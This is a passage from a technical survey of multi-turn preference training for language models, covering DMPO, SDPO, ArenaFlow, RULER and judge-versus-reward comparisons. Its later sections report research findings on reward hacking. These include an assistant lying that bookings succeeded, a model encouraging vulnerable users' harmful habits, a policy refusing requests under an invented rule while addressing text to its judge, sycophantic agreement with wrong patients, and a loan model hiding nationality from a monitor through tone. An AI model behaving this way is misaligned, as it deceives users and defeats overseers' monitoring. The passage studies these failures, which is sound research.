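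The same experiment shows that looking ahead isn't enough by itself. The version of REBEL that trains on any turn, but starts from the fixed dataset's histories, did much worse than the untrained model on the first dataset, winning only 34.4% of comparisons. On the second dataset it won 78.6%. Covariate shift from those histories may partly explain the poor result on the first dataset, but it doesn't explain why the two datasets differ so much.

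### Why DPO doesn't carry over unchanged

REFUEL can drop Z(x) because both messages start from the same state. DPO relies on the same trick. For a single reply, the best policy under a KL penalty satisfies

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, and two replies to one prompt share Z(x), so it cancels.

In a conversation, each turn has its own Z, which depends on the state at that turn. Two lessons from the same prompt are usually in different states by turn two, so their Z terms no longer match. Xiong and colleagues showed that this mismatch does no harm if the conversation so far fully determines each outside reply, but with a human user, the randomness of the replies remains in the formula.

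Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) proposed a fix called DMPO in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*. DMPO compares how often two policies reach each state and take each action there, whereas an ordinary KL penalty compares only what they do in each state. These frequencies form the state-action occupancy measure, which gives later turns less weight through a discount factor γ. The measure is a single distribution over all state-action pairs, so it needs only one normalizing constant Z for the whole problem.

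That Z still appears once for every turn, so it cancels only if the two trajectories have the same length. Suppose β · log Z is 0.3, and ignore the discount. A four-turn winner then carries an extra 1.2 and a nine-turn loser an extra 2.7, leaving a gap of 1.5 that has nothing to do with quality. DMPO divides each trajectory's total by its discounted length, so both sides carry 0.3 and the term disappears. The loss becomes

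loss = −log sigmoid( sum over winner's turns of β · φ(t, T) · log-ratio − sum over loser's turns of β · φ(t, T) · log-ratio )

φ(t, T) = γ^t · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

Here log-ratio means log(π / π_ref) for the message at that turn, t counts turns from zero, and T is the trajectory's length. With five turns and γ = 0.9, the weights φ are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. With γ close to zero, only the first turn counts, and DMPO becomes ordinary DPO on that turn.

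These weights follow a fixed schedule, regardless of what happened in the trajectory. If the teacher's only mistake was in turn five, DMPO still puts most of the blame on turn one. So DMPO mainly fixes the mathematics of comparing trajectories of different lengths, and does little to improve credit assignment.

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on a simulated shopping site, science experiments in a text world, and household tasks. They always treated expert trajectories as winners and the model's own attempts as losers, so they used no judge. When the losers included attempts full of repeated actions or meaningless words, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons across two 7-billion-parameter models. Its gains were at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, smaller than its largest loss of 0.041. DPO's performance fell quickly as the losing trajectories got longer, while DMPO's did not, which is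 better evidence than these small gains that the length correction works.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a language agent may not be able to reach the ideal solution in their derivation, because each new state contains the whole history. They describe DMPO as a good approximation. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, argue that DMPO also counts the discount twice and that its length correction has no rigorous justification.

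### Comparing only the turns that matter

Ma and colleagues avoid the length problem by comparing stretches of equal length. They trained models on role-played social situations, such as negotiations, where each character has a private goal. When a conversation goes badly, GPT-4o finds the turn where the model went wrong. The program restarts the conversation just before that turn, samples five new continuations and keeps the best one if it improves on the original. GPT-4o then picks the stretch of the new conversation responsible for the improvement, usually three turns, and the program pairs it with an equally long stretch of the old one. The model is trained on these pairs with DPO's loss, summed over the turns in each stretch.

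Like REFUEL, this method restarts from a shared point, but at a turn chosen by a language model instead of at random. It also excludes the greetings and other harmless turns of the losing conversation from the update. Three of the researchers checked GPT-4o's choice of faulty turn in 40 pairs. On average, they judged it correct in 27, unclear in 11 and wrong in 2.

The table shows how well an 8-billion-parameter Llama model achieved its character's goal, on a scale from 0 to 10. ETO is an earlier method that adds up DPO's log-ratios over whole conversations without correcting for length.

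| Training method | What it compares | Goal score against a copy of itself | Goal score against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4-turbo only | – | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| DPO | One message | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| ETO | Whole conversations | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| DMPO | Whole conversations, corrected for length | 8.28 | 8.00 |
| SDPO | Stretches of equal length | 8.56 | 8.13 |

Methods that use several turns did better than DPO on a single message. DMPO and ETO performed equally well, so the length correction made no visible difference here. SDPO did best, although its lead against GPT-4o is small and each figure comes from a single test.

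Ma and colleagues also tried stretches of unequal length. When the losing stretch was longer than the winning one (three turns against one, or five against three), training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a conversation. When the losing stretch was shorter, training worked but gave worse results than equal lengths. These results fit the worry about the leftover Z, which makes it a little puzzling that ETO works so well with whole conversations of different lengths. Ma and colleagues suggest that the imbalance matters less when it is small relative to the total length.

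Training on higher-scoring continuations didn't always produce a better model. The improved continuations scored higher when GPT-4-turbo wrote them than when the model wrote its own. But when each trained model talked with a copy of itself, the one trained on GPT-4-turbo's continuations scored only 8.11, compared with 8.42 for the one trained on its own. This is probably because the smaller model would rarely have written messages like GPT-4-turbo's.

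### Passing a ranking down to single steps

DPO-style methods learn from pairs, but a tournament ranks a whole group. ArenaFlow, by Zhang and colleagues, keeps ArenaRL's seeded tournament and has the judge also identify the pivotal steps in each match, the ones that contributed most to the win. The judge has already read both attempts, so this takes little extra computation. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, language model calls rose from 240 to 248 and tokens from 1.52 million to 1.97 million.

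Steps named in later rounds count for more, because the attempt had to beat stronger opponents there. In a tournament with D rounds, round m has the weight

w_m = exp(η · m/D) / (sum of the same expression over all rounds)

where η now sets how steeply the weights rise. The program adds up the weights of the rounds in which the judge named a step, and divides by the highest total in that attempt. This gives each step a credit g between 0 and 1. The step's advantage is then

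A_step = A + max(A, 0) · g

where A is the attempt's advantage from its rank.

For example, the winner of an eight-attempt tournament has an advantage of 1.53. The three rounds have weights of 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45, and η is 1. If the judge selects the winner's third step in rounds one and three, that step's total weight is 0.68, the highest in the attempt, so its credit is 1 and its advantage doubles to 3.06. If the judge selects the fifth step only in round two, that step's credit is 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47, and its advantage is 2.25. All other steps keep an advantage of 1.53.

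The formula can add credit only to attempts that ranked in the upper half. A foolish step in the winning attempt still gets 1.53, and an excellent step in a losing attempt gets the same negative advantage as the mistakes around it. In the opening example, ArenaFlow could therefore single out the winning teacher's best explanation, but it would still reward the rude remark.

ArenaFlow's judge also writes down strategies that helped an attempt win, and the program adds the most useful ones to the policy's prompt on later tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested ArenaFlow's parts separately by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan trips.

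| Version | Win rate on travel plans (%) |
|---|---|
| ArenaRL, without initial fine-tuning | 35.9 |
| ArenaFlow without the written advice | 41.2 |
| ArenaFlow without credit for single steps | 48.6 |
| ArenaFlow with equal weights for all rounds | 51.1 |
| Full ArenaFlow | 55.4 |

The full method beats ArenaRL by almost 20 points, but step credit accounts for only part of that. Removing step credit lowers the win rate by 6.8 points, while removing the advice lowers it by 14.2. Each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so the effect of step credit isn't certain, though removing it lowered the results on all five kinds of travel task.

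On research reports, ArenaFlow reached a win rate of 69.1%, compared with 54.7% for ArenaRL, when both skipped the initial fine-tuning on example trajectories. ArenaRL with fine-tuning had reached 64.3% on the same benchmark, so ArenaFlow's lead over that version is much smaller. On travel plans, fine-tuned ArenaRL had reached 41.8%, and ArenaFlow's lead remains large.

The method depends on the judge naming the right steps. Zhang and colleagues had three experts mark the pivotal steps in 200 comparisons and took the majority view. About 82% of the steps the judge named were pivotal according to the experts, and the judge found about 77% of the steps the experts had marked. The choice of judge didn't seem to affect the final result much. Qwen3-Max was both the judge in the main experiment and one of the two evaluators, which could have inflated the win rate. But training with GPT-5 as the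 judge, which was not an evaluator, gave a similar win rate of 56.8%.

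## Judge scores tested against hand-crafted rewards

Most of the experiments so far compare one preference method with another, so they don't show whether a developer who already has a usable reward formula should replace it with a judge. Replacing it could do harm because a comparison, unlike a numerical reward, doesn't show how much better the winning attempt was, and because the judge may prefer the wrong attempt.

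### A price replaced by comparisons

Lang and colleagues measured the first kind of harm in Car Dealer. They fine-tuned two 770-million-parameter T5 models on the task's published conversations, one as the dealer and one as the customer. Ordinary reinforcement learning used the sale price as the reward. For the preference methods, they computed the preference between two conversations by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to their prices. The table shows the average reward over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

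| What the dealer learned from | Method | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The price itself | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.4 ± 0.3 |
| Preferences computed from the price during training | MTPO | 57.1 ± 0.2 |
| A preference model trained on such preferences | MTPO | 58.6 ± 0.3 |
| A reward model trained on such preferences | Multi-turn RLHF | 53.2 ± 0.3 |

Learning from comparisons lowered the dealer's reward by about 2% in one version of MTPO, the self-play method, and not at all in the other. Oddly, the preference model did better than the exact preferences it was trained to imitate, though it can't contain more information about prices than they do. Differences of a point or so probably come from details of training. The reward model's five-point shortfall is harder to dismiss, especially since the preferences followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as reward modeling assumes.

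The labels in this experiment came from the same price that the test measured, not from a judge. The result therefore shows how little a dealer loses when it learns from a perfectly informed labeller's comparisons instead of numbers. A real judge might misread the price or care about something else.

Yu ran a similar test on four simulated control problems, again with labels computed from the true score. On each problem, there was no significant difference between GRPO with numerical scores and a version with comparisons. The results were precise enough to establish that the two were within 10% of each other only on LunarLander, where the policy lands a small spacecraft. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, PPO with numerical rewards scored 4,488, GRPO with numerical scores 1,622, and the comparison version 1,481. Most of the gap between PPO and the comparison version therefore seems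 to come from the algorithm, not the use of comparisons.

Training on comparisons can also produce different behaviour from training on numerical rewards, even when every label is right. Suppose one dealer always sells the car for 50, while another sells it for 52 nine times out of ten and loses the sale the tenth time. The second dealer averages only 46.8 but wins 90% of the comparisons, so training on comparisons favours the second dealer. When Yu tested a simple choice of this kind, comparisons led to the option with the lower average in all 20 runs. GRPO with numerical rewards also led to that option every time, because dividing by the group's standard deviation makes a rare, large loss count like an ordinary one. Removing the division fixed the problem. A trainer who worries about rare disasters therefore has reason to keep the numerical rewards and check how the algorithm uses them.

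### RULER and an independent test

OpenPipe compared real judges with hand-crafted rewards when it launched RULER, its method for scoring a group of attempts in one judge call. It trained small Qwen 2.5 models on four production tasks, including customer support. The RULER-trained models beat the best prompted frontier model on all four tasks and beat models trained with hand-crafted rewards on three. In Latent Space's *Why RL Won* (2025), OpenPipe's co-founder Kyle Corbitt says the judge didn't need to be especially good. On one task, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge did better than any frontier model.

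RULER's leads over the hand-crafted rewards were small. OpenPipe calls them slight in its documentation, and Weights & Biases, which now offers RULER as part of its training service, claims only "matching or exceeding" hand-crafted rewards on three of four benchmarks on its product page. If the two kinds of reward were equally good, RULER would still win at least three of four tasks 31% of the time. OpenPipe also ran the tests itself, on a product it wanted people to use. The result also depends on how much effort went into the hand-crafted rewards, since a weak one is easy to beat. The launch results make it plausible that a judge can match a decent hand-crafted reward, but they aren't strong evidence that it is better.

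*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) independently compares judge scores with task-specific rewards, though mostly on single replies. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and chat. In one condition, GPT-5 scored each answer. In the other, people had chosen a reward for each kind of task, such as a correct final answer for mathematics or passing the tests for code. The rewards for translation and chat relied partly or wholly on trained reward models, so not all were hand-crafted.

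| Test | Llama untrained | Llama, task-specific rewards | Llama, GPT-5 judge | Qwen untrained | Qwen, task-specific rewards | Qwen, GPT-5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 60.5 | 42.4 | 72.0 | 32.0 | 95.3 | 92.0 |
| Harder mathematics | 49.8 | 40.0 | 43.2 | 19.8 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| LeetCode programming problems | 11.2 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 21.5 |
| Average of nine tests | 37.8 | 33.6 | 39.9 | 29.1 | 44.4 | 45.9 |

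Training with the judge gives the better average for both models. GPT-5 also graded the chat and translation tests, which could have favoured the models it trained. But those models also lead on the six mathematics and coding tests that a program checked, averaging 30.1 against 22.8 for Llama and 35.8 against 34.4 for Qwen.

Llama's large gap is suspicious, though, because rewarding correct answers made the model much worse at answering school mathematics problems correctly. The reward is unlikely to have caused that, so something else probably went wrong in that run. With Qwen, the two kinds of reward give similar results, except on the LeetCode problems.

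A judge's advantage on the LeetCode problems is surprising, because running the tests is a nearly ideal way to check code. This may be because the tests give no credit for partial progress. The untrained Qwen model solved 6.3% of the problems, and at that rate about 60% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. GRPO learns nothing from the test results in those groups, while a judge can still rank the closest attempt highest. But the Llama model did worse with the judge on the same problems, so the lack of partial credit can't fully explain the results.

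### When the formula omits a requirement

The best reason to use a judge is that it might account for a goal that the formula leaves out. Yu tested this with LunarLeft, a version of LunarLander where the spacecraft also has to finish on the left half of the landing pad. The original hand-written reward doesn't depend on which half the spacecraft lands on. The judge, a small Gemini model, received the requirement in plain English.

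In place of one verdict for a whole flight, Yu's method uses comparisons at several points along it. Eight flights begin from the same state. At certain moments, the judge compares what happens from then until the end in each flight that is still going. A win counts as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and the advantage is the average:

advantage of flight i at time t = average of its results against the other flights still running at t

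Suppose five flights are still going at step 100, and the rest of one flight beats three of the others and loses to the fourth. Its advantage is (3 − 1) / 4 = +0.5. By step 200, only three flights remain, and the rest of that same flight loses to both others, so its advantage is −1. Training encourages what the policy did around step 100 and discourages what it did around step 200. A single verdict on the flight would have given both moments the same credit.

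The frequency of comparisons made a large difference in some of Yu's tests with computed labels. On HalfCheetah, comparing whole trajectories scored −39 and comparing at every step scored 1,094. The gap was almost the same with numerical rewards, at 2 and 1,123, so the low scores came from spreading one result over the whole trajectory. Comparing at every tenth step worked about as well as comparing at every step, with a tenth of the labels.

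In LunarLeft, the judge ranked written descriptions of the remaining flights every 20 steps, and the actions in between shared the resulting advantage. The table shows how the flights ended after training with PPO (first two rows) or step-by-step comparisons (other rows).

| Training signal | Runs | Landed | Crashed | On the left, among flights that didn't crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 10 | 81% | 5% | 52% |
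| Hand-written reward with a penalty for the right side | 10 | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Comparisons computed from the reward with the penalty | 10 | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Judge with the first descriptions | 5 | 0% | 100% | – |
| Judge with better descriptions | 5 | 27% | 30% | 99% |

When the judge was given the better descriptions, between 97% and 100% of the flights that didn't crash finished on the left, as required, in every run. Under the hand-written reward, about half did. The judge's share was also higher than the share from comparisons computed from the true objective. The judge had been told that finishing on the right fails the requirement "even if the landing is otherwise good", and it seems to have given the side more weight than the 80-point penalty did.

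However, only 27% of the judge-trained flights landed, and the rest crashed or ran out of time. If landings were split between the sides in the same proportion as all flights that didn't crash, about 27% of the judge-trained flights landed on the left, compared with 42% (0.81 × 0.52) for the hand-written reward. Training on the hand-written reward may therefore have met the full goal more often, even though only the judge took the left-side requirement into account.

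That estimate may be unfair to the judge, because many flights that run out of time have practically landed. Yu found that 76% of the flights that reached the time limit in an earlier LunarLander set were already standing still on both legs. The simulator withheld the landing bonus only because the engines were still firing slightly. If the same was true here and these flights counted as landings, the judge would come out ahead, with roughly 59% on the left compared with 48%. The judge's instructions asked for low fuel use but didn't require the engines to stop before a landing counted, and most people would probably agree with the judge that the spacecraft had landed.

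The omission was also easy to fix by hand, with a line of code that subtracts 80 points for a finish on the right (second row of the table). LunarLeft shows that a judge can convey a requirement written in words, but not that this works better than a formula that includes the same requirement.

### What the judge could see

In Yu's first attempt, every flight in all five training runs crashed. The judge had passed a test beforehand, choosing the landing on the left in 98% of pairs with one landing on each side. But a policy crashes when it has just begun to learn, so almost every early comparison was between two crashes.

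The descriptions of those crashes didn't mention the spacecraft's speed or whether its legs had touched the ground, so a near-landing looked much like a high-speed impact. Yu added these details at up to five moments in each flight and just before the end. The judge's accuracy on clearly different crashes rose from 74% to 78%, and some of the policies learned to land. On nearly equal crashes the judge was still right only 53% of the time, which probably explains why so many flights never landed.

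The same thing could happen with a language model. A judge given only a travel agent's final answers can't distinguish an attempt that found the right train but misread the time from one that invented everything. A trainer should therefore test the judge on bad attempts from the untrained policy as well as on a clear success and a clear failure.

### Where the human design goes

In LunarLeft, Yu chose the facts in the descriptions, the wording of the requirement and the moments to compare, although nobody wrote a formula for the judge. These choices served much of the usual purpose of a reward formula. Changing the descriptions alone turned a complete failure into a partial success.

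With RULER, much of that work goes into the system prompt and the rubric. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, Corbitt describes how his team develops a rubric with customers:

1. The customer writes down what good and bad outputs look like.
2. A judge scores a batch of outputs, and the customer checks some of the highest and lowest scores.
3. The team corrects the rubric until the scores look reasonable, then trains the model for about 30 or 40 steps.
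4. The customer checks the new outputs, and the team corrects the rubric again.

The team usually does three to eight of these short runs before a long one. When the model picks up a bad habit, the usual remedy is to add a judge that penalises it. People repair hand-written rewards in a similar way, by adding a term for each failure. A sentence such as "keep it shorter" is easier to write than a formula, and OpenPipe estimates that RULER makes development two to three times faster. But someone still has to read the outputs and decide what is wrong with them.

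In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues use a separate rubric for each problem as the training signal when no program can check the answer. A rubric for one medical question can list the facts that a good answer needs, which a general rubric can't, but a person or model has to write thousands of rubrics.

The simulator needs design too. Corbitt told Latent Space that the problem of assigning rewards is "fairly solved", and that building a realistic environment is the big remaining manual task. The first claim seems too optimistic given the crashes in LunarLeft and the three to eight rounds of rubric changes. The second fits the evidence better, because in Suh and colleagues' experiment the judges were the same for both assistants, and the choice of simulated user decided whether people noticed any improvement.

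A developer who drops the hand-crafted reward still designs the training signal, but does so mostly through English text and choices about what to simulate and show. More people can write that text, since a teacher can describe a good lesson without knowing how to program, but its effects are harder to predict. A developer can calculate a formula's reward for a given sale price in advance, but has to run a judge to find out how it will apply "clear and enthusiastic".

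### When to keep a programmed check

A program is still the better choice when the goal is exactly defined and the program can check whether the policy met it. It applies the same rule every time and takes almost no compute. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with phone agents, rewards from programs that inspected the phone produced a better agent than rewards from any of the three judges, although the same programs also ran the final test. Programs are also well suited to checking sums, dates and limits. For example, ArenaRL's trained model added up the costs in a hiking plan wrongly, an error that a short script would catch.

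Many tasks combine goals that a program can check, such as keeping a travel plan within budget, with goals that it can't, such as making the trip pleasant. OpenPipe's software lets developers add a programmed reward to RULER's score, although OpenPipe says this isn't usually necessary. Another option is to multiply the two. If the budget check gives 1 to plans within budget and 0 to the others, a plan over budget gets zero however attractive it is. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would calculate for four plans with this check.

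| Plan | Judge's score | Within budget | Judge alone | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | No | +1.39 | −0.47 | −0.99 |
| B | 0.7 | Yes | +0.28 | +1.03 | +1.15 |
| C | 0.6 | Yes | −0.28 | +0.85 | +0.84 |
| D | 0.4 | No | −1.39 | −1.41 | −0.99 |

The judge alone would train the policy to write more plans like A, which the user can't afford. The sum and the product both favour B and C, but the sum still ranks A above D, while the product doesn't distinguish between these two failures. If all four plans were over budget, the product would be zero for each and the policy would learn nothing. The sum would still train the policy on the judge's preferences, which would help it improve in other ways but also reward the most attractive plan that breaks the budget.

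The size of the programmed reward matters. RULER's scores run from 0 to 1, so a bonus of 1 guarantees that a plan within budget never ranks below one over budget. With a bonus of 0.1, the totals would be 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and plan A would win again. OpenAI's fine-tuning interface lets the developer choose the formula that combines text checks, Python programs and other graders. Choosing that formula brings back a little of the hand-crafting that the judge was supposed to remove.

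Feng and colleagues choose a scorer for each request instead of using a single formula. A language model agent writes a checking program for tasks such as mathematics and code, and finds a suitable reward model for tasks such as chat. This mixture had the best average with both models, at 41.7 for Llama and 47.2 for Qwen, compared with 39.9 and 45.9 for the GPT-5 judge. Removing the checking programs made results worse in mathematics and coding, while removing the specialised reward models hurt chat and translation.

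The mixture's leads over the judge are under two points, but it also used much less compute. An 80-step training run took about 120 million tokens and 288 GPU hours with GPT-5 as the judge, compared with 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU hours with the mixture. That difference would be a good reason to let a program check whatever it can, even if the two were equally accurate.

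## How training can exploit the judge or the simulated user

A judge can agree with people most of the time and still be a poor training signal, because training changes the replies that the judge has to read. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The noise is the judge's random error, and the bias is its consistent error, such as a preference for long text, flattery or claims that the reply is correct. Reward hacking occurs when the bias, averaged over the policy's replies, grows during training.

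Suppose a judge's only error is to treat a certain phrase as a sign of quality, and the untrained policy uses that phrase in one reply out of 1,000. A test on the untrained policy's replies would put the judge's accuracy at 99.9%. If each update multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.2, half of all replies contain it after 38 updates, and the judge is then wrong half the time. This can happen without the policy understanding the judge, as long as it occasionally produces the phrase and gets rewarded for it.

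### Why more turns add opportunities

The policy's early messages also affect what the user says later, and the judge uses the user's words as evidence of how well the policy did. For example, a tutor that asks only easy questions gets a transcript full of correct answers. If an assistant talks the user out of a difficult request, the transcript shows no failed attempt at it.

Long conversations might make hacking harder, because a stock phrase looks odd when the judge sees it four times in a row, and a single reward for many messages gives a less precise training signal for each one. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* by training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a counsellor, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences.

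When the counsellor wrote single replies to recorded conversations, the share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The counsellor's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of counselling conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while its score from the reward model kept rising. In the multi-turn version, the counsellor wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. Its MindEval score again rose and then fell as the reward kept rising, and it used some of the same exploits, such as asking several questions at once.

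The reward in the multi-turn version was the average of the replies' scores, so a judge that read the whole conversation at the end might notice more of the repetition. Still, this result is the most direct evidence that extra turns don't prevent reward hacking.

### Simulated users who reward deception

An earlier experiment produced much worse behaviour than stock phrases. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in tasks lasting one or two turns. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant told users that the booking had succeeded,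 or suggested that they might not want to travel after all.

In another task, users talked to the assistant as they would to a therapist, and some gave good ratings when it encouraged their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

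Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the safety tests, which may be worse than having no effect because the model then looks safer than it is.

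The researchers chose tasks where they expected trouble and used prompts to set how the simulated users reacted, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often real feedback would reward deception. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce more harm than with one or two. They expected manipulation to become more effective as algorithms for long conversations improved.

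Later work found that a policy can exploit a simulated user without deceiving anyone, by learning its quirks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained one tool-using agent with a nearly deterministic DeepSeek model as the user, and another with a more random version. The first agent earned higher training rewards but got worse when GPT-4.1 played the user. The second earned lower training rewards, but its performance with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the first agent's.

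A model can learn to agree with users even when correct answers earn a higher reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis that was wrong in half of the cases. The reward was 1 for matching the doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. The model learned to agree with mistaken patients, presumably because agreeing is much easier than making a diagnosis.

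### Deceiving a stronger judge

In these experiments, a separate benchmark or a different user revealed the problem. A stronger judge doesn't always do so. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, designed an experiment in which one model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold-standard" judge, meaning that its scores counted as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

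1. The gold-standard judge scored about 164,000 training examples from 0 to 9.
2. The researchers trained smaller Qwen judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce these scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned in writing first, after learning to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning.
3. They trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, with one of the smaller judges supplying the reward.
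4. The gold-standard judge scored the policies' replies to 1,000 new prompts.

The table compares five of the smaller judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance, with 100 as perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Gold-standard scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
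| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge before training barely predicts the result of training. With judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained with, while the gold-standard judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With judges that had learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, the gold-standard judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

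When the researchers read the replies behind this apparent success, they found that a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. It refused, cited an invented rule against the request, and added text telling the judge that the refusal was correct. It did this consistently in the more than 100 examples they read. The gold-standard judge's prompt already contained rules against such tricks, and rewriting it several times to target this one didn't help either.

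The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment, GPT-4.1, which compared pairs of replies to different prompts in the popular benchmark Arena-Hard. On creative writing, the Llama policy beat the benchmark's baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6% of the time, a higher score than Gemini 2.5's. On a set of hard prompts, it scored only 39.1%. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. This policy made up extra requirements in its replies and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own. Comparing replies instead of scoring each one therefore does not prevent this kind of exploit.

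These were all single replies. In a conversation, a user who gets an absurd refusal would probably complain, and the judge would read the complaint. But a judge of whole trajectories also reads every message the policy wrote, so text aimed at the judge could appear in any of them. Telling the judge to ignore instructions in the transcript, as Yue and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution, but Liu and colleagues' failed attempts suggest it isn't enough. gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025, and only the Llama policies became this effective at deceiving them, so newer judges may be harder to deceive.

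### Predicting which error training will find

Judges make many kinds of error, and training may never find most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a way to predict the first one it will exploit. They call the predictor a pattern's exposure:

exposure = replies per step × share of replies with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 replies per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of replies and that the judge wrongly rewards 60% of the time produces an average of 6.1 wrongly rewarded replies per step. A pattern that the judge wrongly rewards 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of replies produces 0.7, so the model should learn the first pattern sooner.

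Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, where a judge compared each answer with the correct one. They chose 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges were known to accept, such as a bare claim to be correct. The untrained model produced these in only 19 of 174,760 replies, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% each. They rotated the shares so that every kind was common in some runs and rare in others, and recorded the exposures before training.

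The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and the model exploited a pattern in 12 of those runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the 12 runs, and the one the model produced most often in only 2. In six further runs with just two patterns each, the model again exploited the pattern with the higher exposure every time.

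The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. The judge accepted about 20% of replies to these problems early in training, so a worthless answer that it accepted was often the only rewarded reply in its group, and GRPO gave that answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, where correct answers were common, the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

This is good evidence that the judge's error rate isn't enough to assess the risk. But the experiment used one small model, short answers and patterns that the researchers had planted. Auditing conversations would be harder, because a strategy can extend over several turns and nobody has a list of strategies to check. Long strategies should at least be rare at first. A strategy that needs three particular messages, each with a 5% chance, would appear in one conversation out of 8,000. But if the judge also rewards partial versions, training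 can build up the full strategy one message at a time.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that strategies spread over several steps are a distinct danger. They define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that gets its reward only by combining at least two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because a reward at the end also reinforces the earlier steps that made it possible. It can therefore find plans that no overseer understands. For example, AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who understood it only after the game. The rules of Go still determined who won, but an imperfect judge may score a baffling plan highly either because the plan is brilliant or because it led to a situation the judge misreads.

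The proposed remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). At each step, the two methods choose the action that maximises different things:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer gives this approval before seeing any results, by estimating how useful the action will be later. The policy gets no reward for setting up a trick that succeeds three turns later. It can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

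In one experiment, a Gemini model decided on made-up loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It then made the decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

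With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one case, it described an English applicant's finances less favourably than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the application, the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as high as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. The researchers ran each method five times.

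The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment. In one experiment, a sign error made the monitor reward mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still used the hidden route.

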